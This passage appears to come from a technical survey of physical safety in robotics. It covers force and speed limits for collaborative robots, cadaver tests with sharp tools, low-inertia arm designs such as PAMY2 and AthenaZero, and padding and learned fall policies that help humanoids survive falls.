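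Taczała suggests using such robots to handle test tubes, place small electronic components, inspect light products and pack cosmetics, but expects them to have little use in car making, metalworking or furniture production. This is because a force of 50 newtons can hold up about 5 kg at most, and a movement of 1 metre takes at least four seconds. A robot on a moving base will usually fall outside the class, because the base counts towards the 10 kg limit.

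### Limits that depend on software and sensors

Most power-and-force-limited robots are in Class II, so they could exceed the limits if nothing stopped them. According to DGUV, they are normally stopped by safety functions that monitor the robot's force or torque, speed and position. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 of the new standard requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. A fair objection is that injury is still possible with such a system, and whether it happens depends on a different set of electronics.

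Like any safety-rated monitor, these electronics work separately from the task policy. They only compare a few measurements with fixed limits, so engineers can test them far more thoroughly than a neural network. This is a large advantage for a robot whose policy changes every week, though it is not a guarantee.

One weakness of force monitoring is that it can respond only after the arm touches something, and the arm then takes time to stop. If an arm keeps moving at 0.5 metres per second for 10 milliseconds after it touches a trapped finger, it compresses the finger by 5 mm. If the finger's stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, the force reaches 375 newtons. DGUV therefore says that force monitoring normally needs speed monitoring as well, so that the arm is already slow enough when contact begins.

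People choose the force and speed limits. The right limits depend on the task, so someone may have to change them when the robot gets a new program or a new part to handle. Joints and brakes also wear. DGUV recommends yearly inspections, and new measurements after a change of program or equipment.

A physical limit still helps when the monitor fails. By the formula, the 15 kg robot would hit somebody's chest with a force of about 1,040 newtons at 2 metres per second, nearly four times the limit for a free impact. A Class I robot with an effective mass of 5 kg would produce about 80 newtons at its top speed, even if all its software had failed.

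### A weak arm with a sharp tool

In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a "wimpy" robot is acceptable for collaborative work if its job is to handle a knife. The answer depends on contact area as well as force, because the same force does more damage over a smaller area. Class I is based on 50 newtons acting on at least half a square centimetre, a pressure of at most 100 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a point of one square millimetre produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre.

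For this reason, the 2025 standard replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which includes the tool, the workpiece and the task. A company that fits a new gripper to a safe arm has a new application and has to repeat the assessment.

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, tested how much a sharp shape affects injury. They dropped weighted metal tips onto the small rear toes of dead pigs (351 impacts) and chicken drumsticks (117 impacts) as substitutes for the human hand. The tips were a wedge, a pointed corner and the edge of a sheet 1.5 mm thick. The researchers varied the mass and speed, then cut the specimens open to look for damage to muscle and bone.

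On the pig toes, most impacts left imprints or cuts in the skin. The pointed corner also injured muscle at speeds above 1 metre per second, even with a mass of 0.6 kg. The sheet injured bone above the same speed when the mass was 2.6 kg. The force that caused each injury varied widely. For example, the corner cut pig skin at an average of 496 newtons and chicken skin at an average of 78 newtons.

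The chicken result of 78 newtons is well below the 140 newtons permitted for clamping in the example above, so a robot could stay within its force limit and still cut somebody. Skin on the back of the human hand is about 2.3 mm thick, which is thicker than chicken skin and within the range for pigs, so the figure for human skin may lie between the chicken and pig results. Heat treatment during slaughter had also toughened the pig skin, so the pig result may make sharp tools look safer than they are.

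Kirschner and colleagues then used the results to choose safe speeds for a real robot arm. They tied pig toes to a wooden wall and programmed the robot to drive a tool into them. With a Phillips screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and an effective mass of 1.5 kg, the robot hit the bone 16 times and left 8 imprints. With the edge of a circuit breadboard at 0.2 metres per second and 1.9 kg, it hit 13 times and left 13 imprints. None of these impacts cut the skin or damaged muscle or bone.

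Robots can therefore carry some pointed tools near people if they move slowly and in a posture that keeps the effective mass low. The evidence for this is limited, because the drop tests had only three repetitions of each condition, and tests on dead tissue can't show whether a living hand would have bruised. The evidence also doesn't cover knives. A screwdriver tip is much blunter than a blade, and a blade cuts most easily when it slides along the skin, a motion that Kirschner and colleagues leave to future research.

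Designers can make many tools less dangerous by changing their shape. DGUV recommends rounded edges, padding and elastic grippers, along with paths that keep sharp edges turned away from the worker. It considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration. A kitchen knife allows fewer of these changes because a rounded or padded blade will not cut. The robot can carry the knife in a sheath, but to cut safely it needs a guard around the cutting board or a rule that keeps people away until it has finished.

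## Reducing the mass that strikes

A lighter arm can work faster near people under the same injury limits, because the permitted speed in the previous section's contact-speed formula rises as the robot's effective mass falls. With an effective mass of 3 kg instead of 15 kg, the example arm could hit a free chest at 1.06 metres per second instead of 0.54, and a trapped hand at 0.30 instead of 0.13. Making the arm's links thinner helps, but in many arms the motors and gears account for more than half of the effective mass.

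### Why gears make an arm feel heavier

Electric motors produce little torque for their weight, so most robot arms use gears. With an *N*:1 gear, the motor turns *N* times for each turn of the joint, and the joint receives *N* times the motor's torque. Suppose the rotor, the spinning part of the motor, has a moment of inertia *I*<sub>r</sub>. When the joint turns at speed *ω*, the rotor turns at *Nω*, so its kinetic energy is

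½*I*<sub>r</sub>(*Nω*)² = ½(*N*²*I*<sub>r</sub>)*ω*²

To anyone pushing on the joint, the rotor therefore feels as if its inertia were *N*²*I*<sub>r</sub>. This is its *reflected inertia*.

An inertia *I* about a joint acts like a mass of *I*/*r*² at a distance *r* from the joint. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² behind a 100:1 gear has a reflected inertia of 1 kg m², which acts like a mass of 4 kg half a metre from the joint. With a 5:1 gear, the same rotor would add only 10 grams there.

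A 5:1 gear multiplies the motor's torque only one-twentieth as much as a 100:1 gear, so the arm needs a stronger motor with a larger rotor. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *ATHENAZERO* that in theory this exchange gains nothing, because an idealised motor of a given mass and output torque has the same reflected inertia whatever its diameter. But real gears add their own mass, inertia and friction, so low ratios do help. Their robot's shoulder motor delivers up to 90 newton-metres through a 5:1 gear, yet its reflected inertia is equivalent to that of only a 25-gram mass half a metre from the joint.

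For an arm with several joints, the effective mass *m* at a point is given by

1/*m* = **u**ᵀ**J****M**⁻¹**J**ᵀ**u**

Here **u** is the direction of the push, **J** converts joint speeds into the speed of the point, and **M** contains the inertia of the links plus *N*²*I*<sub>r</sub> for each motor. The result depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the push. A straight arm gives way easily to a push from the side but hardly at all to a push along its length, because that push cannot turn any joint.

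### Why software cannot soften the first blow

A robot can also measure a push and command its motors to yield, which makes the arm feel lighter than it is. Morgan and colleagues report that this kind of force feedback typically reduces the apparent inertia of the motors by a factor of four to six at most. Like the force monitoring in the previous section, it starts too late to help with the first impact.

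*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes tests at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club, in which a 14 kg lightweight arm struck the head of a crash-test dummy at up to 2 metres per second. The peak of the impact lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds and was almost over before the torque in the joints began to rise. The researchers then let the arm react to collisions, in some tests using a sensor at the point of impact to trigger the reaction as fast as possible. None of the injury measures changed, because the motors could not remove the arm's kinetic energy in time.

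Larger machines can react even more slowly. Kim, Llado and Sentis (2015), in *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms*, describe a wheeled base that takes about 100 milliseconds to detect a collision and reverse. Such a reaction is still useful because it can stop the robot from continuing to push somebody against a wall. But to reduce the first peak in contact force, a designer has to lower the robot's speed or physical mass, or cover it in something soft.

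### Two motors for each joint

Zinn, Khatib and colleagues (2002), in *Towards A Human-Centered Intrinsically-Safe Robotic Manipulator*, calculated that a PUMA 560, a widely used industrial arm, would need more than five inches (13 cm) of soft covering to hit a person's head safely at 1 metre per second. They looked for a way to reduce the arm's effective mass instead.

Moving the motors to the base and driving the joints through cables makes the arm lighter. But a light cable drive is flexible, so a motor in the base cannot make quick corrections without making the arm vibrate. Zinn and colleagues therefore used two motors for each joint. A large motor in the base, connected through a spring and a cable, supplies the large, slowly changing torque needed to hold up the arm and its load. A small motor at the joint, with a low gear ratio, supplies the small, quickly changing torque needed to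 correct errors. In a collision, the spring keeps most of the large motor's reflected inertia out of the impact.

On a two-joint prototype, this arrangement reduced the effective inertia by almost a factor of ten. With the base motors alone, the arm could follow commands that varied up to about twice a second, with an error of about 0.04 radians at the shoulder. Adding the small motors raised this to five times a second and reduced the error to about 0.004 radians.

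The drawback is complexity, since each joint needs two motors, a spring and a cable. Zinn and colleagues suggest using paired motors only for the joints nearest the base, and ordinary small motors in a compact wrist.

### Springs that change stiffness

A series elastic actuator is a motor that drives its joint through a spring. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) distinguishes it from a variable stiffness actuator, whose stiffness can change while the robot is working.

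Bicchi and Tonietti (2004), in *Fast and Soft Arm Tactics*, compared how much speed these designs must give up for safety. For each design, they calculated the shortest time in which a joint could move from rest at one position to rest at another while keeping the impact of an unexpected collision at any moment below an injury limit. They gave every design its best possible controller, so any difference in time came from the mechanics.

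Their measure of injury was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which the car industry uses in crash tests. It combines the average acceleration of the head, *ā*, with the duration of the impact, *T*:

HIC = *T* × *ā*<sup>2.5</sup>

In one collision model, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) grows with the robot's speed to the power 2.5, so a limit on HIC sets a limit on speed. The quickest safe motion for a rigid joint is to accelerate at full torque to that limit, hold the speed, then brake at full torque.

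A spring separates the motor from the link during an impact, which allows a higher top speed. But a joint with a soft spring is slow to start moving and wobbles when it stops, so a fixed spring works best at moderate stiffness. A joint with variable stiffness can be stiff at the start and end of a movement, when it is slow, and soft in the middle, when it is fast. In Bicchi and Tonietti's calculations, a variable-stiffness joint outperformed the paired motors of Zinn and colleagues if its stiffest setting was at least three times as stiff as its softest.

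One way to build such a joint is to have two air muscles pull on it from opposite sides, like the biceps and triceps. An air muscle is a rubber tube in a braided sleeve that shortens when it inflates. Raising the pressure in one muscle turns the joint, and raising it in both makes the joint stiffer. Pressures between 0.5 and 4.5 bar give a ninefold range of stiffness. Bicchi and Tonietti acknowledge that a real mechanism would gain less than they calculated, because changing stiffness takes time. Air muscles in particular respond slowly and need a supply of compressed air.

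### What the crash tests showed

Haddadin and colleagues found a mistake in these early calculations. The HIC formula requires acceleration in multiples of *g*, but Bicchi and Tonietti used metres per second squared, as did Zinn's group in a 2004 paper. This makes HIC too large by a factor of 9.81<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 300. Zinn and colleagues' estimate of five inches of padding probably contains the same mistake.

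The correction undermines HIC as a safety limit for robots. Bicchi and Tonietti had calculated that one of their light arms could safely move at up to about 2 metres per second. With the right units, the limit becomes 19 metres per second, which is faster than nearly all robot arms can move.

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) can miss fractures caused by robots because it measures life-threatening injuries at the speeds of car crashes, where tests usually begin at about 10 metres per second. Haddadin and colleagues tested industrial robots weighing from 54 to 2,350 kg. Even the largest, hitting a simplified dummy head at 3.7 metres per second, scored only 246, within the best band of the car-safety rating. Yet the impacts produced forces of thousands of newtons, enough to break facial bones.

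Above a certain mass, making the robot heavier hardly changes the peak force on a head that is free to move. Being hit by an extremely heavy robot at walking speed is much like walking into a wall. A robot of effective mass *m*<sub>R</sub> produces √(*m*<sub>R</sub>/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)) times the force of that worst case, where *m*<sub>H</sub> is the mass of the head. The table uses a 4 kg head and compares each robot with a 15 kg one at the same speed. The two heaviest correspond to the larger industrial robots in the tests.

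| Effective mass of robot | Peak force, head free to move | Peak force, head trapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 50% | 26% |
| 3 kg | 74% | 45% |
| 15 kg | 100% | 100% |
| 67 kg | 109% | 211% |
| 1,870 kg | 112% | 1,117% |

Cutting the effective mass from 15 kg to 3 kg reduces the force on a head that is free to move by only about a quarter, while halving the speed halves the force. Reducing the mass makes much more difference when the head is trapped.

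Haddadin and colleagues estimated that a heavy robot could break most of the bones they studied in the face and skull at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, and that at 2 metres per second even a light arm could break the upper jaw. They think these worst-case estimates may be too cautious by about a factor of two. They also had the light arm hit a volunteer in the chest at up to 2.7 metres per second and in the head at up to 1.5, without injury.

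The tests also gave less reason to add springs to the joints. The 14 kg arm has no deliberately soft joints, but its gears and torque sensors flex slightly, which was enough to keep the motors' mass from contributing to the first few milliseconds of a head impact. In simulation, softer joints did not reduce the peak force. They might reduce it for softer parts of the body, where contact lasts longer. A spring can also store energy and release it, swinging the link faster than the motor could, so in the worst case a soft joint may be more dangerous than a stiff one.

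### PAMY2, an arm pulled by strings

*Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (Guist, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes PAMY2, a robot arm about the size of a human arm with a moving mass of only 1.3 kg. Its air muscles sit in the base and pull on strings that run through tubes to the joints.

The researchers tested PAMY2's safety by driving the arm into a force gauge. The peak forces were similar to those others had measured for two commercial arms, the Franka Emika Panda and the Universal Robots UR5e, but PAMY2 was moving almost four times as fast. By the contact-speed formula, an arm that produces the same force on a fixed target at four times the speed has about one-sixteenth the effective mass.

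PAMY2 then ran for about 25 days without a break, making random and often fast movements, and showed no significant wear. It also learned from scratch, by trial and error, to smash table-tennis balls. It trained with a real arm and a simulated ball, so a bad shot couldn't send a ball out of reach. The racket reached 12 metres per second, and the trained robot returned real balls at about 20 metres per second. An earlier version of the arm, trained with the same learning settings, hit the ball about half as fast and less accurately.

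The only protective measure the researchers added to the training was a small penalty for pushing the joints to their limits, because doing so would have worn out the arm. Needing so little protection is a large practical benefit for a learning robot, which can explore fast movements without anyone forbidding rough ones in advance.

PAMY2 gives up some capability in return. It has only four joints, so it needs an extra wrist to hold a racket at any angle. The strings rub against their tubes, which causes wear and makes the arm harder to control. Guist and colleagues reduced this friction with slippery plastic tubes, oil and ball bearings. Air muscles are also hard to model because their behaviour changes with temperature and depends on how they have just moved. The arm is therefore less precise and repeatable than one with electric motors.

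Guist and colleagues warn that it could still cause serious injury if it hit someone at full speed. The air supply is another hazard because, as Zinn and colleagues point out, compressed gas stores a lot of energy and pneumatic controls respond slowly.

### AthenaZero, an arm with low gears

In September 2026, Morgan and colleagues at the RAI Institute in Massachusetts presented AthenaZero, a robot with two seven-jointed arms on a fixed base. It uses electric motors with low gear ratios, some of them placed closer to the body than the joints they drive. The elbow motor sits further up the arm and drives the joint through a belt, the wrist motors sit near the elbow, and the hand motors sit in the torso, connected to the fingers by 1.8-metre cables. Each arm weighs 6.0 kg beyond the shoulder, compared with 4.5 kg for a human arm and 11.1 kg for a Franka Research 3, a commercial arm with gear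 ratios of at least 80:1.

The researchers swung a 1 kg pendulum into each robot's wrist at about 1.2 metres per second and divided the impulse by the speed the wrist gained.

| | AthenaZero | Franka Research 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 0.48 N s | 0.98 N s |
| Speed gained by the wrist | 0.58 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Effective mass | 0.83 kg | 3.3 kg |
| Peak force | 124 N | 208 N |

Morgan and colleagues describe AthenaZero's effective mass as roughly a tenth of a conventional arm's and comparable to a human's. Their one direct measurement, taken in a single posture and direction, shows a fourfold reduction. Peak force fell by only 40%, partly because the pendulum used in the test was also light. The calculations show an advantage along the whole arm, with AthenaZero's upper arm having about the same effective mass as the far end of a commercial arm. A soft gripper, by contrast, helps only if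 the gripper is what hits someone.

The low inertia also lets the arm accelerate quickly. AthenaZero threw a tennis ball at 30.8 m/s and a baseball at 21.4 m/s, the latter into a target 25 cm square from 7.3 m away. It hit 27 of 33 pitched balls with a bat. It caught balls at up to 18.3 m/s, but reliably only up to about 13.4 m/s.

This design makes the robot's work slower and less precise. The hand came to rest about 3 mm from its target without a load and 12 mm away with a 1.8 kg load, which is accurate enough for catching a ball but not for many assembly jobs. The motors get hot because they hold up loads with little help from gears, so the designers aimed for holds lasting minutes instead of indefinitely. At full reach, the robot can't hold more than 2 kg for long. Friction in the long cables also weakens its grip.

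Further work might ease some of these limits. The researchers gave cooling a low priority, and the electronics they bought limit the motors to 70 amps, though the motors can briefly take 130. More current would make the arm stronger for short movements such as throws, but it would also produce more heat.

### Where a light arm can still do harm

These comparisons hold the speed or the force constant, but a bad controller may drive the arm as fast as the motors allow. A motor that pushes with force *F* over a distance *d* gives the arm a kinetic energy of *Fd*, whatever the arm's mass. The 29-newton push over half a metre in the previous section supplies 14.5 joules, which is enough to bring a 15 kg arm to 1.4 metres per second or a 3 kg arm to 3.1 metres per second.

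If each arm then hits a free 4 kg head, the 15 kg arm puts 3.1 joules into the impact and keeps moving with most of its energy. The 3 kg arm puts in 8.3 joules, more than half of its energy, and its peak force is about 65% higher. Making an arm lighter without weakening its motors or limiting its speed can therefore make the worst collision more severe.

AthenaZero could do much more damage than that. At 15 metres per second, about half the speed of its fastest throw, an effective mass of 0.83 kg would put about 77 joules into a head that is free to move. Haddadin and colleagues cite drop tests on cadaver heads in which skull fractures usually began at about 50 joules.

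Haddadin and colleagues identify a case in which even a light robot can seriously injure a person by clamping them. When the robot's arm is almost straight, a small torque at the elbow can produce a very large force along the arm's length, as when somebody pushes a stuck door with a nearly straight arm.

Anything the robot carries also adds to the mass that strikes. Three kilograms of shopping would raise AthenaZero's measured effective mass from 0.83 kg to about 3.8 kg and the Franka's from 3.3 kg to 6.3 kg, shrinking AthenaZero's advantage from a factor of four to less than two.

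Thrown objects are a separate danger because the arm's effective mass has no effect on them after release. AthenaZero's baseball had 33 joules of kinetic energy, close to the 37 joules at which the forehead can fracture, according to one study cited by Haddadin and colleagues. The ball can hit someone far outside the arm's reach. A rim would not contain it, since an object thrown straight up at 21.4 metres per second rises about 23 metres.

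The designer could rule out such throws under any controller by combining light links with motors that cannot turn fast. Collisions with the arm would still be gentle, but it would be too slow to play baseball.

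## Robots that survive falls and collisions

Rims, weak motors and light links prevent harmful events or make them milder. A designer can also expect the robot to fall and collide, and build it to keep working afterwards. This does not prevent injuries, but for the robot itself a fall is irrecoverable only if it breaks something or leaves the robot unable to get up.

Thicker metal makes a robot tougher, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* that it also makes the robot heavier, so it hits the ground with more energy and has to be stronger still. The alternatives include padding, joints and fingers that give way, parts that are quick to replace, smaller bodies, and bodies that still work upside down.

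### Small bodies and quick repairs

When a robot of mass *m* topples and its centre of mass drops by a height *h*, the fall releases an energy of *mgh*. Among robots of the same shape and materials, mass grows with the cube of the robot's height and *h* grows in proportion to it, so this energy grows with the fourth power. A robot half as tall has one-sixteenth of the energy to absorb.

*ToddlerBot* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid that is 56 cm tall and weighs 3.4 kg. The humanoid that Wang and colleagues tested is 1.38 m tall and weighs 42 kg. If each robot's centre of mass starts at half its height and ends at floor level, a fall releases 284 joules for the larger robot and about 9 joules for ToddlerBot.

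ToddlerBot survived up to seven falls before something broke. A break is still irrecoverable in the strict sense, because the robot cannot repair itself, but a person could print a new part in 21 minutes and fit it in another 14. ToddlerBot's parts cost under $6,000 in total, compared with $57,000 for the Unitree G1, a popular humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. But the robot is too small to work with most objects sized for people, and it can't see over a kitchen worktop.

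A larger robot can also survive repeated falls. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports that a two-legged robot fell 38 times, sometimes onto concrete, with two failures, caused by loose screws and glue. The researchers usually had it running again within five seconds. They left out the arms for simplicity, so the robot had fewer parts to break but could not handle objects.

Damage from a fall depends on where the robot is hit as well as how hard. *Design of Q8bot* (2025) describes a miniature four-legged robot that its designers dropped onto a hardwood floor from increasing heights. When the robot landed on its front or underside, the legs passed the shock to the motors, which failed. The body resisted impact better. Replacing a failed motor took under two minutes.

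*Rhoban Football Club* (2019) reports a similar problem with humanoid football robots, which could fall up to 20 times in a game and often broke a neck motor. After several attempts, the team concluded that protective software was not enough and added arcs of 3 mm piano wire to the front and back of each robot. Far fewer neck motors broke after that, though many shoulder motors still did.

Random exploration can damage a robot even without a bad fall. *RealAnt* (2020), which describes a cheap four-legged learning robot, reports cracked parts, stripped gears and overheated motor electronics. The robot's designers switched to motors with a torque limit and a temperature sensor, and printed slightly flexible legs. A torque limit slows the robot. A joint limited to half its torque accelerates half as fast and takes about 40% longer to move from rest to rest.

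*Towards an Extremely Robust Baby Robot With Rich Interaction Ability* (Alhakami, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes a limb that combines several of these measures. It has rubber hinges, easily replaced parts where failure is most likely, and redundant cameras, so it can keep working if some of them fail. After training, the limb needed an average of 1.1 movements to bring a target into view with all its cameras working, and 2.8 with one or two switched off. The researchers had to restrict the wrist to 150 of its 180 degrees because the cables jammed at the extremes. They note that soft robots resist damage better than rigid ones but are less dexterous and powerful.

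### The Open Ant

Lupu and colleagues built the Open Ant so that people without a background in robotics could run long learning experiments on a real machine. It weighs 1.2 kg and has a round body 15 cm across and four printed legs, each with a motor at the hip and another at the knee. Its joint limits prevent the legs from striking each other. It can also walk on its back, so a trial can continue after the robot rolls over, even though it never turns itself upright.

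Lupu and colleagues tested two learning algorithms in five 80-minute trials each. The simpler algorithm, SARSA(λ), chose among eight preset leg movements. In every trial, the robot learned within about an hour to walk competently but slowly, at 2 to 4 cm per second. The second algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, uses neural networks to set the joint angles directly. It also produced stable walking in all five trials, and the robot moved about more. The researchers shortened the initial phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly to spare the hardware.

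These trials followed a good deal of repair and redesign. The table lists the failures the researchers describe.

| What failed | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tips of the feet | Repeated impacts wore holes in them | Flexible plastic "socks" |
| Hip cover | Stress from walking | Stronger connection |
| Leg shell | Somebody overloaded it by hand | Internal ribs |
| Leg housing | Accumulated stress | Stronger connection |
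| Outer shell | Loose screws | Tighter screws |
| Gears and motor | Plastic gears wore down and excess glue got in | Metal gears in the dearer version |
| Knee motors | Overheating | Larger motors with heat sinks |
| Power connector | Vibration interrupted the contact | Direct connection to the circuit board |
| One leg, during a trial | Possibly a missing screw | Repair within ten minutes |

Many of these faults, such as holes worn in the feet, appear only after a robot has been in use for a long time, which would not happen if it broke a leg in its first fall.

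The most frequent remaining problem was the cable tangles mentioned earlier, which a person had to clear. The cables supply mains power so that people don't have to interrupt the robot to change its batteries. Soft Actor-Critic caused more tangles than SARSA(λ), probably because it made the robot move more. Some of the weaker policies trained in simulation also tangled the real robot often, so this hazard still depends on the policy. Lupu and colleagues suggest retractable cables, pulleys or rotating connectors.

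Once a robot can recover from its most frequent failure, the next most frequent one limits how long it can run without help. Suppose a robot gets stuck after a fall once every 10 minutes on average, tangles its cable once every 40 minutes and breaks a part once every 400. Together, these failures require somebody to step in about every 8 minutes. If the robot can recover from its falls, the interval rises to about 36 minutes, and about 90% of the remaining stops are tangles. If the cable problem is solved too, the interval rises to 400 minutes, and broken parts are the only remaining cause.

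Durability made the standard Open Ant more expensive. Its parts cost about $2,200, while a version with plastic-geared motors costs about $500 and weighs 0.98 kg. The cheaper robot also learned to walk in all five of its trials with Soft Actor-Critic. But its motors are rated for only 0.28 newton-metres of torque, and the researchers estimate that its knees need 0.54 to carry the body. In a test that held the joints still under a heavy load, one knee motor overheated and shut down after about half an hour.

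The body plan also limits what researchers can learn from the robot. Lupu and colleagues rejected a walking humanoid because people would have had to keep picking it up. A four-legged robot with no hands avoids that work but can't practise tasks such as opening a drawer.

### A gripper that learned through collisions

A robot arm usually hits things with its hand first. *BaRiFlex* (Jeong, Bahety and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-fingered gripper designed to absorb such collisions. Its motor is *backdrivable*, meaning that pushing on the fingers turns the motor. The gear ratio is only about 1.5:1, so the gears multiply the motor's inertia by 2.4, compared with 10,000 for a 100:1 gear. Springs in the fingertips and flexible inner surfaces absorb more of the shock, while rigid links keep the fingertips aligned for pinching small objects.

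The researchers pressed the fingertips of four grippers towards the wrist by up to 40 mm. BaRiFlex was the softest, pushing back with 22 newtons at 40 mm. The Franka Hand, a rigid gripper common in robot-learning laboratories, was the stiffest. BaRiFlex showed no wear after 200 pushes.

The gripper then learned to pick up a cube from a table by trial and error, choosing between movements with more or less tabletop contact. It hit the table 49 times without damage and without forcing the arm to stop, and after 175 steps it reached a 100% success rate.

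This is useful evidence that a soft gripper can let a robot make early mistakes without damage, but it comes from one cube on one table. Each round of training included only eight evaluation attempts, so the perfect score may rest on very few grasps. The researchers didn't put a rigid gripper through the same training, so we don't know whether it would have broken. The 49 collisions without damage are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% per collision. Even a thousandth of that rate would mean repairs over the hundreds of thousands of attempts in QT-Opt.

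BaRiFlex's main drawback is its weak grip. Its fingertips can press continuously with 11 newtons, compared with 70 to 140 for the Franka Hand. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, two fingertips pressing with 11 newtons each can hold about 0.7 kg, which is less than a full one-litre bottle. At 70 newtons each, they could hold over 4 kg. BaRiFlex can hold more when its fingers wrap around an object, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that heavy, smooth objects may slip out. With only two fingers, it also has little ability to turn an object in its grasp.

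### Padding for a falling humanoid

Padding protects a robot whatever its controller does, even when the motors have lost power. Wang and colleagues used a material that is soft under slow pressure but stiffens within a millisecond under a sudden blow. When they dropped a 5 kg weight onto it from 1 metre, a 6 mm layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 25.8 kilonewtons, and a 12 mm layer cut it to 11.2.

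Researchers simulated 1,300 falls of a 42 kg robot to find where it hit the ground hardest, then padded those places. Without padding, the real robot suffered serious damage after one or two dynamic falls, including cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. The padded robot kept working through more than thirty falls. In further tests, it survived tumbling down a long staircase and a 3-metre drop.

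The padding had little effect on the robot's movement. The joints kept their full range, and the motors ran no hotter after ten minutes of walking. Older methods have greater drawbacks. Wang and colleagues note that inflatable covers take up space, restrict movement and trap heat, while airbags work only once and protect only some parts of the body. Nobody yet knows how well the new padding will withstand repeated impacts and changes in temperature and humidity. The padding also leaves the cameras and other sensors exposed.

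Padding alone can't guarantee that a robot will never break. A high enough drop will break any robot, and thirty successful falls don't prove that every fall is harmless. But a designer can limit the height of the drop by keeping the robot on a level floor with no stairs. There, it can fall no further than its own height unless it jumps, so the designer knows the worst fall the padding must withstand.

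### Useful actions during a fall

Surviving a fall lets a robot try again, but it may learn nothing from the fall itself. Heim and Spröwitz (2018) studied this problem in *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, using the simulated runner described earlier. At the top of each hop, the runner's controller chooses a landing angle for the leg. If at least 67.5% of the runner's energy is potential energy at that moment, some choice of angles can keep it running forever. Below that level, every available angle leads either straight to a fall or to a lower hop, so the runner will eventually fall.

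The learning program received a reward for each hop. A bad controller falls at once from every safe starting state and gets no reward. If slightly different controllers also get none, the program cannot tell which changes would help. Starting in a doomed state can solve this problem because different leg angles work there, so the same bad controller may manage another hop or two before it falls. The program can then learn which adjustments add a hop.

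When Heim and Spröwitz included doomed starting states, the range of controller settings that gave a learning signal grew by 79%. Nearly doubling the randomness of the controller's choices enlarged it by only 13%. They then trained the runner from 50 randomly chosen controllers. Including doomed starts increased the number of successful training runs by 60%, although the program went back to safe starts once the runner averaged more than three steps. They had excluded initial controllers with little chance of learning from safe starts, which should have favoured training from safe starts alone.

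They conclude that a robot should be sturdy enough to survive failure and should still be able to affect the outcome while it is failing. If it topples rigidly, its actions make no difference, but if it can stumble for a few steps, they can make the result better or worse. Whether it can stumble depends on its body, so this is a task for the mechanical designer.

The evidence comes from a simulation with one state variable and one action, where falls do no damage. A real robot would fall every time training started it in a state from which it could not avoid falling. Heim and Spröwitz suggest doing this part of the training in simulation, but they also want robots that can do it in the real world.

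### Learning how to fall

A robot can also reduce the damage by how it moves during a fall. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to protect itself. One small neural network monitors the robot's tilt and joint movements and predicts when a fall is unavoidable, on average 0.41 seconds before impact. A second network then takes over from the walking controller. Training penalized this second network for large forces on the body and joints, and weighted contact on the head and hands at least a thousand times as heavily as contact elsewhere.

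Meng and colleagues compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In "damping", the motors resist movement without holding any particular pose.

| Response to the fall | Contact with protected parts | Average peak contact force |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 99% | 4,036 N |
| Hold a standing pose | 82% | 3,132 N |
| Damping | 56% | 3,138 N |
| SafeFall | 0.7% | 1,279 N |

SafeFall eliminated 99.3% of the collisions with vulnerable parts that occurred when the robot kept trying to walk. The remaining 0.7% would be about 35 falls in 5,000. On the real robot, the peak impulse was 22% lower than with damping. The researchers report that the robot made protective movements and its sensors were not damaged when they pushed it, tripped it at 3 metres per second or made it step off a 30 cm platform.

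This is a large improvement and requires no new hardware, but the protection depends on a learned controller, so it can't guarantee that the robot won't be damaged. The controller needs working sensors, motors and power, and a power failure may have caused the fall. It is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls on stairs and from ledges often cause the worst damage.

The predictor can also raise false alarms. In simulation, it classified 0.06% of stable states as falls. At 50 checks a second, that could mean nearly two false alarms a minute if the errors were independent, and each might send a steady robot to the floor. The simulated walks were deliberately rough, so ordinary walking should cause fewer. The predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers gently pushed the real robot.

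The choice of penalties matters too. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) first rewarded a simulated G1 for bracing itself with its arms. It learned to hold them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. With different rewards, it learned to bend each arm into a triangle that spreads the load. Shi and colleagues point out that a person can sacrifice an arm to save the head, but a commercial robot has to stop work when any part breaks.

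A robot that lands undamaged still has to get up. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a two-legged robot to fall softly into a pose chosen by the user. The user could choose a pose from which a separate program can make the robot stand up. The trained policy brought the real robot down without damage. Strauch and colleagues argue that preparing for falls can be better than trying to prevent every fall, because prevention may restrict what the robot is allowed to do.

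### What the robot lands on

A robot that survives its fall may still crush whatever is underneath. Padding helps by spreading the force on both the robot and what it hits. When Wang and colleagues pushed their robot over, padding reduced the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When the robot's arm hit a punching bag, padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. But 8.0 megapascals is 800 newtons per square centimetre, still eight times the pressure on which the standard bases its class of very weak robots.

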